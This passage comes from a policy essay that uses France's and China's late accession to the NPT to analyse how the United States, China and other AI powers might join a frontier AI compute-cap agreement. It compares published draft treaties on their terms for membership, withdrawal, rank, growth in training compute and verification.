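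In 1968, countries with small arsenals made the monopoly argument against the two countries with the largest. Kratsios reverses it when he claims that safety rules protect established companies. He may be right that large companies can follow heavy rules more easily, but most of those companies are American, and he said in the same speech that the four largest planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

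To de Gaulle, independence meant a nuclear force that France alone built and controlled. China's effort to develop its own chips follows a similar logic. Chinese commentators told Asia Times that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200 chips while it built up its own industry.

American officials' appeals to sovereignty resemble France's mostly in wording. The United States already leads in AI, so an agreement would not put it under the control of a stronger country. Kratsios also recommended that other countries achieve "real AI sovereignty" by buying the best available technology, much of it American. Such reliance on American technology would hardly have fit de Gaulle's idea of independence.

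The understanding on military AI resembles the promises of restraint that France made in 1968 and China made in 1984 outside a treaty, since each government remains the judge of its own conduct. It is even closer to the unsigned 1985 understanding about Pakistan.

The French pledge nevertheless had an advantage over anything the United States and China have promised on AI. It referred to a published treaty with definite rules, against which other governments could check French exports. Frontier AI has no such standard. The White House accord gives foreign governments even less to rely on, because it is between the American government and companies.

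### Which AI state corresponds to which nuclear state

Second-rank AI powers may be the closest parallel to France and China in 1968. France and China had very small arsenals compared with the superpowers, and the treaty could take effect without them. An AI agreement could probably also take effect without Britain, France or India, though their researchers, companies and markets would make each country worth including.

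France, India and Britain have taken different positions on AI than they took on the NPT in the 1960s. France refused the NPT but has signed both AI declarations. India, which still rejects the NPT as discriminatory, hosted the New Delhi summit and won support from almost all the leading AI states. Britain was one of the NPT's three depositaries but did not sign the Paris declaration. None of the three is known to have refused a binding limit on frontier AI, for the same reason that the two leaders have not.

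China is harder to classify. It has experienced exclusion, as both it and France did in the nuclear age, and it uses some of the same language. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September visit that neither country should stand above the other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*. But in 1968 Beijing was outside the United Nations and denounced a treaty that others had written. It is now a permanent member of the Security Council, proposes its own institutions and negotiates directly with Washington.

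In that respect, the United States and China look more like the countries that drafted the NPT than those that joined it late. Their matching announcements of September 2026 recall the identical drafts that Washington and Moscow submitted in 1967, although the announcements commit the two governments only to talk. The NPT worked without France and China because it mainly restricted countries that had no nuclear weapons, but a serious AI agreement without either the United States or China would leave out most of the activity it was meant to limit.

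The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the NPT's text partly because both wanted to keep the bomb from third countries, especially West Germany. The United States and China also lack a similar motive for limiting AI, since they now compete to supply it to other countries, the Americans through their export programme and the Chinese through their partnerships. They may still share an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from criminals or from each other's less careful companies, and Xi has spoken of preventing misuse. But the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their own arsenals, while a limit on frontier AI would fall first on American and Chinese developers. Both governments would therefore have to accept the kind of restriction that the NPT placed on other countries.

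## What the case suggests for bringing AI powers into an agreement

The NPT exempted its drafters' own arsenals, but researchers who have drafted agreements on frontier AI give the leading states no such exemption. They usually propose a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computing power used to train an AI system. They measure this computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

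France and China gave up little by joining the treaty. Their case can support three conflicting pieces of advice for AI: starting with the states that are willing, refusing to start without the leading AI states, or acting before those leading states have built what the agreement would limit.

### Terms in the published drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) borrows some principles from the NPT. The draft treaty would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. It would take effect sixty days after only two states had ratified it. Any other state could join later and would take on the same duties thirty days after depositing its instrument of accession. No state would have special status, whether it was a founder or joined later.

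Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead propose an agreement founded by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI much more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. They would also prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The two founders would form an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Other states could join the agreement, but the founders would decide whether to admit them to the Council. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, without ratification by the other members.

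*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is mainly about how a compute cap should loosen or end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that a few states with much less capacity do not.

| | Needed at the start | Late joiners | States outside | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three depositaries and 40 other states | Accession at any time, with rank fixed by the 1967 test | Members may sell them nuclear goods under safeguards | 3 months' notice |
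| Miotti | Any two states | Accession at any time, with no special rank | No ban on selling them chips | 6 months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | May join, but the Council controls its own membership | Members normally refuse them AI chips and may act against dangerous projects | 12 months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters |
| Finke | NATO members and China (assumed) | Members press them to sign | Some remain outside (assumed) | 4 months' notice |

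The terms for leaving an agreement depend partly on who has stayed out of it. Finke imagines an outside country that has obtained enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took about four months, so he thinks members need to be able to leave in about that time. (He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three.) If every state capable of frontier AI joined, he would drop the withdrawal clause. A country that stays out can therefore weaken an agreement before training anything, because members will want to be able to leave quickly.

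Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw, but it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The remaining members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. They could do the same to a state that had never joined.

De Gaulle's France would have found the MIRI agreement's terms far harder to accept than those of the NPT, which let it keep its arsenal whether it joined, stayed out or left. But staying out would also have been harder, because a country outside the MIRI agreement would lose access to most of the world's advanced chips. In the 1970s, a country outside the NPT could still buy a reactor as long as the reactor was open to inspection.

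### Starting with the willing

The NPT took effect without France and China. As more countries joined, France eventually became isolated in the European Community, which is the best-documented reason for the timing of its decision to join. France could not have been isolated in this way if the other countries had waited for it before starting.

A treaty that takes effect early also sets a standard for states that stay out. If the NPT had remained a draft until all five nuclear powers agreed, France's pledge to act as a party would have meant much less.

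An AI agreement should also settle a late joiner's rank in advance. The NPT had already fixed the rank of France and China, so they could join without bargaining over it once their reasons for staying out weakened. An AI agreement could do the same by stating now which seat and which votes the United States or China would have on joining. None of the three AI drafts combines an early start with a reserved place like this.

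Some proposals would reward members of an agreement and penalize outsiders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries outside. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) finds that existing agreements use such rewards. For example, the IAEA helps its members with civil nuclear energy, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons helps with peaceful chemistry.

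French and Chinese behaviour only weakly supports the idea that rewards would be enough to bring AI powers into an agreement. The prospect of easier fuel supplies did not persuade France to sign the treaty in the 1960s, and the prospect of American reactors did not persuade China to sign in the 1980s.

Penalties would also be difficult to apply to the United States, where NVIDIA designs most of the world's AI chips. A coalition of other countries would have some leverage, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their security, and they would have to use that leverage against it. This is the weakest point in the case for starting with the countries willing to join, because pressure worked on France when its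 closest partners were already in the treaty, and the closest partners of the United States may prefer to stay out of an AI agreement with it.

### Making the leading states founders

Scher and colleagues give the clearest reason for including the leading countries from the start. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke similarly puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

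On this view, the NPT is a precedent for including the leading powers from the start as much as for waiting for holdouts to join. The United States and the Soviet Union were both members from the first day. The treaty could work without France and China because it mainly restricted other countries, but a compute cap without the states that have the largest training runs would prohibit only what its members cannot yet do.

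Following this advice may mean waiting a long time. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of the bomb. They think an agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding about what would make AI stable. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist, and suggest approaching it in stages. The United States and China might first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital services. They could then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs, before negotiating any binding limit.

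A two-member Council would also invite France's old complaint about joint control by two powers, because Britain, France and India would have to join an agreement that Washington and Beijing could rewrite without them. Boudreaux and colleagues find a similar problem in the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will never regard a plan that locks in one country's lead as fair.

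Scher and colleagues partly answer this objection, because the cap in their MIRI draft would apply equally to every country. The draft would give its two founders more power than other members but not more rights, whereas the NPT gave five states both. A government that cares about independence may still object to the draft. For the founders, losing Britain or India for a while would be less damaging than losing each other.

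### The warning against waiting

France and China joined the NPT when it required little of them, and signed the test ban only after they had finished their tests. If holdouts join once an agreement no longer gets in their way, then waiting for them to sign will restrain them very little. This argument is also an inference from the history, although writers on AI share parts of it.

A state that joined an AI agreement late would bring everything it had built in the meantime. Scher and colleagues explain why this would make the agreement harder to operate. As more countries acquire chips, inspectors have more places to search, and governments may begin to build secret facilities. Limits on training are also no longer enough once someone has trained a system that can do great harm just by running, or that can automate much of AI research. The agreement would then have to control how people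 use existing systems, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues also think that the opportunity may close within a few years. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), they cite a forecast that leading laboratories could pass dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but the argument about accumulated chips and trained systems doesn't depend on an exact year.

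Pushing for an earlier agreement might not have worked. France and China refused even the NPT's light terms in 1968, so they would presumably have refused a stricter treaty more firmly. The warning against delay is strongest for rules that would have restricted the two countries, such as the 1963 test ban, but they had the most reason to reject those rules. An early agreement binds more but is harder to get, and neither France nor China accepted a real sacrifice early.

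### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and listed the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. Private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the technology changes very quickly.

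Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts, show which policies would fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history in general. It is weaker for the narrower question of why a holdout joins, because some of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI affect that decision.

Commercial value is probably the most important difference between the two cases. French warheads earned nothing, so keeping them within a treaty had no effect on trade. Frontier AI systems earn large sums, and a cap would reduce what companies could sell. France's exports of reactors and fuel are a closer parallel. France finally accepted full-scope safeguards as a condition of these exports, at some cost in sales, when other European suppliers did the same. This suggests that a government will give up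 sales more readily when its competitors do too.

Private ownership of AI adds another step. De Gaulle and Mao controlled their countries' weapons programmes, but an American president who joined a compute cap would have to impose it on companies. This would be difficult, but Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its firms comply with the ban on chemical weapons.

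AI also poses a danger with no direct nuclear equivalent, because developers can publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to copy. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see this as a limit on controlling AI through chips. A state that joins an agreement late could already have published a powerful model, and joining would not get it back.

Finally, two countries are a very small sample. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing lessons from a single historical case, and France and China are barely separate cases if the French announcement influenced the Chinese one. Their experience can show that something is possible, such as a treaty working without important states, but not how often it happens.

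### Rank without a licence to exceed the cap

A compute cap could not give the leading AI states the kind of special status that France and China received in the NPT. If those states had a right to train above the cap, their systems would continue to grow and the agreement would limit only the countries that were behind.

However, an agreement can also give countries rank through their role in governing it. Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its governing board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, while its general conference elects the other 22. A seat gives a country influence over the agency without exempting it from any rule. Similarly, both founders have a veto on the Executive Council in the MIRI draft but must obey the same cap as everyone else.

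Scher and colleagues also cite cases in which leading powers accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START required Washington and Moscow to retire thousands of warheads. Those states made cuts because their rivals did the same, with little regard for rank. A leading AI state may likewise care more about what its main competitor gives up than about its own rank.

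The MIRI draft nevertheless contains a rule similar to the 1967 cut-off. It would forbid new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing systems. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Countries whose companies had built such models before the agreement took effect would keep them, and nobody else could train an equivalent. Miotti's draft would also ban the possession and use of systems above its cap.

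The MIRI article on training does not settle what happens to models that late joiners have already trained. Suppose a holdout trains a much larger system two years after the agreement begins, and then joins. If it may keep the system, it gains from having stayed out. If it must delete the system, it has a strong reason not to join. The NPT avoided this problem by letting France and China keep everything they had built since 1968. An AI agreement could avoid it with a rule, announced from the start, that no country may bring in a system trained above the cap after a certain date.

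If an agreement offers late joiners a special status, it also needs a test of who qualifies. The NPT's test, whether a country had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, worked well. That date was eighteen months in the past when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to qualify. A nuclear explosion is also hard to hide or fake, and only governments had carried one out.

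The obvious replacement would be a training run above a certain size before a past date. But companies often do not publish how much computing power they used, and Scher and colleagues could not find a confident estimate for many well-known models. Governments would also have to decide which country the run counts for when a company based in one country trains a model in another.

Counting chips might be easier. Manufacturers keep sales records, and the MIRI draft would require each member to register its large clusters within 120 days. A seat could go to every state that had more than a set number of AI chips on its territory on a past date. This would favour countries that host foreign companies' data centres and leave out those that matter because they make chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries with particular leverage over AI development might also sit on the Council. Negotiators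 could therefore end up naming the states instead of using a rule, which is quick and clear but much harder to defend as a principle.

Negotiations would show whether a seat with a veto is enough to bring the AI powers into an agreement. It would be enough if American or Chinese negotiators accepted the same cap as everyone else in return. If they insisted on an exemption for their own largest systems, they would be asking for the kind of status France and China received as recognised nuclear-weapon states, which exempted them from the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons.

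### How long a holdout could stay out

France's arsenal grew about fifteenfold in its 24 years outside the NPT. The computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown much faster. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the research group Epoch AI, according to which it increased 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. This works out at about 4.5 times a year:

1,500,000,000^(1/14) ≈ 4.5

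At that rate, training compute would grow fifteenfold in about 22 months, as much as the French arsenal grew in the 24 years France stayed out of the NPT. If a leading AI state delayed joining an agreement by two years, training compute would grow about twentyfold (4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20) in that time.

The growth rate may have changed since 2024, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on the exact rate. Even if compute now grows only threefold a year, it would increase ninefold in two years and match the French increase in about two and a half years.

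The comparison leaves out improvements in training methods. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years, each operation would be worth about nine at the start. With twentyfold growth in compute as well, the largest training run would be equivalent to one about 180 times the size of the largest at the outset.

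The calculation shows only how quickly a holdout could move away from the conditions the negotiators had in mind. It does not mean that the systems would be 180 times more dangerous, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Similarly, having fifteen times as many warheads did not make France fifteen times more dangerous.

A country that starts well behind could stay out longer without doing the same harm. The next table shows when such a country would reach the cap, depending on the size of its largest training run when the agreement began. The slower rate is an assumption about how fast its training runs might grow if members refused to sell it chips.

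| Largest run at the start | Time to reach the cap at 4.5 times a year | Time to reach the cap at 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the cap | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| One hundredth | 3.1 years | 6.6 years |
| One thousandth | 4.6 years | 10 years |

An agreement could therefore work without a second-rank state for perhaps one to three years if there were no chip controls, and for longer if there were. Scher and colleagues similarly expect a third country to take a couple of years to catch up. The agreement could not work for nearly as long without a leading state, because that state is already at the cap or above it.

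Better methods shorten these times and make each run more productive. If its methods kept improving at the old rate, a country at one hundredth of the cap could reach the abilities the cap was meant to prevent in less than two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to revise the limit regularly, and Miotti would have members review it at least once a year. Scher and colleagues go further by proposing to restrict research on better training methods. They admit that such a restriction is normally a bad idea, but argue that without it, the compute needed to build dangerous AI would eventually fall to what ordinary computers can provide.

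Chip controls may be evaded too. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip, into China. China's own chip industry is also growing.

The disagreement over delay would narrow if researchers knew how fast the largest training runs are growing, how many advanced chips are in countries likely to stay out of an agreement, and the smallest amount of compute that has produced a clearly dangerous ability. They can estimate the growth rate and the number of chips now. The amount of compute is the most important, but they may learn it only after somebody has trained a system with that ability.

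### Whether a shared shock could bring them in

Some supporters of an AI agreement hope that a serious accident or attack would change governments' minds. Hatz's review reports that Zaidi and Dafoe found that governments seriously discussed proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed extreme, because the atomic bomb had made such an impression. But the Baruch Plan failed as the Cold War began and governments guarded their sovereignty. Several works in the review add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger.

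Diplomatic isolation during the events of 1989 to 1991 probably helped push France and China to join the NPT. No nuclear disaster frightened them into it. The case is therefore weak evidence that an AI accident would bring holdouts into an agreement, and better evidence that a change in their relations with other countries might.

An accident could even make agreement harder. A government whose hospitals or power stations had suffered an AI-assisted attack might want stronger AI of its own for defence, and it might blame a rival. Finke notes that if the absence of incidents were a reason to relax a cap, anyone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident. A state that wanted a cap could likewise exaggerate an incident, and other governments would know this.

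Ordinary AI incidents are probably too common to have the effect that 1989 had. Finke cites a database that records 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A few more would hardly surprise anyone, so a shock would have to be much larger or very clearly linked to frontier systems.

It is still unclear whether AI incidents influenced any government in 2026. The most likely sign that they did is the channel for communicating about incidents that the United States and China announced in September. The two presidents had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, so no later incident can have caused that decision. A later incident could have prompted the channel, or the White House accord with AI companies a few days afterwards, but the dates alone do not show that it did. Neither measure limits frontier AI, so even if an incident did prompt one of them, its effect was modest.

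Dated official records helped to explain the French decision, and they would settle the matter here too. US or Chinese government papers could show who first proposed the incident channel, and whether either government changed its position on binding limits after a particular incident.

### Checking a pledge before a treaty exists

A government unwilling to join an AI agreement might still promise to behave as if it had. When France made such a promise in 1968, it could refer to a finished treaty. An AI power without one could borrow a standard from a published draft, such as the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that both Miotti and the MIRI team propose. Other governments would then know what the promise meant, but they would still need to check whether the state was keeping it.

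They could check some things from outside. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so a centre with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether centres with 1,000 chips could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

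Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. By the MIRI team's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, so a training run that broke a compute cap might look from the outside much like a few hours of ordinary business. A promise to build no data centre above a certain size would therefore be much easier to check than a promise to respect the cap, although it would limit AI less precisely.

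Checking the cap itself requires access to the chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors on site, because today's chips cannot report their own use reliably enough. They cite an estimate that secure devices for this purpose would take two to five years to develop. Baker, whose study Hatz discusses, is more hopeful than most and argues that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than checking nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

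The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspections and relies on what its members report. The Soviet Union belonged to it but ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A legal obligation without inspections failed to prevent this, so a voluntary pledge on AI would deserve even less trust.

But a state can invite inspectors without joining a treaty. France and China could do this before 1992 because the IAEA already existed and had model agreements to offer. For AI, two governments could start on their own, as the MIRI team suggests, by giving notice of large training runs and testing inspection methods on each other's data centres.

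A trial could show whether other states can verify such a pledge. One government would let foreign inspectors monitor a large data centre for several months, while the company running it secretly carried out a few training runs above the agreed limit. If the inspectors reliably found those runs without learning the company's secrets, other states could check a pledge before any treaty took effect. If the inspectors missed the runs, each government alone would judge whether it was keeping its pledge on AI, as France did with its own pledge.
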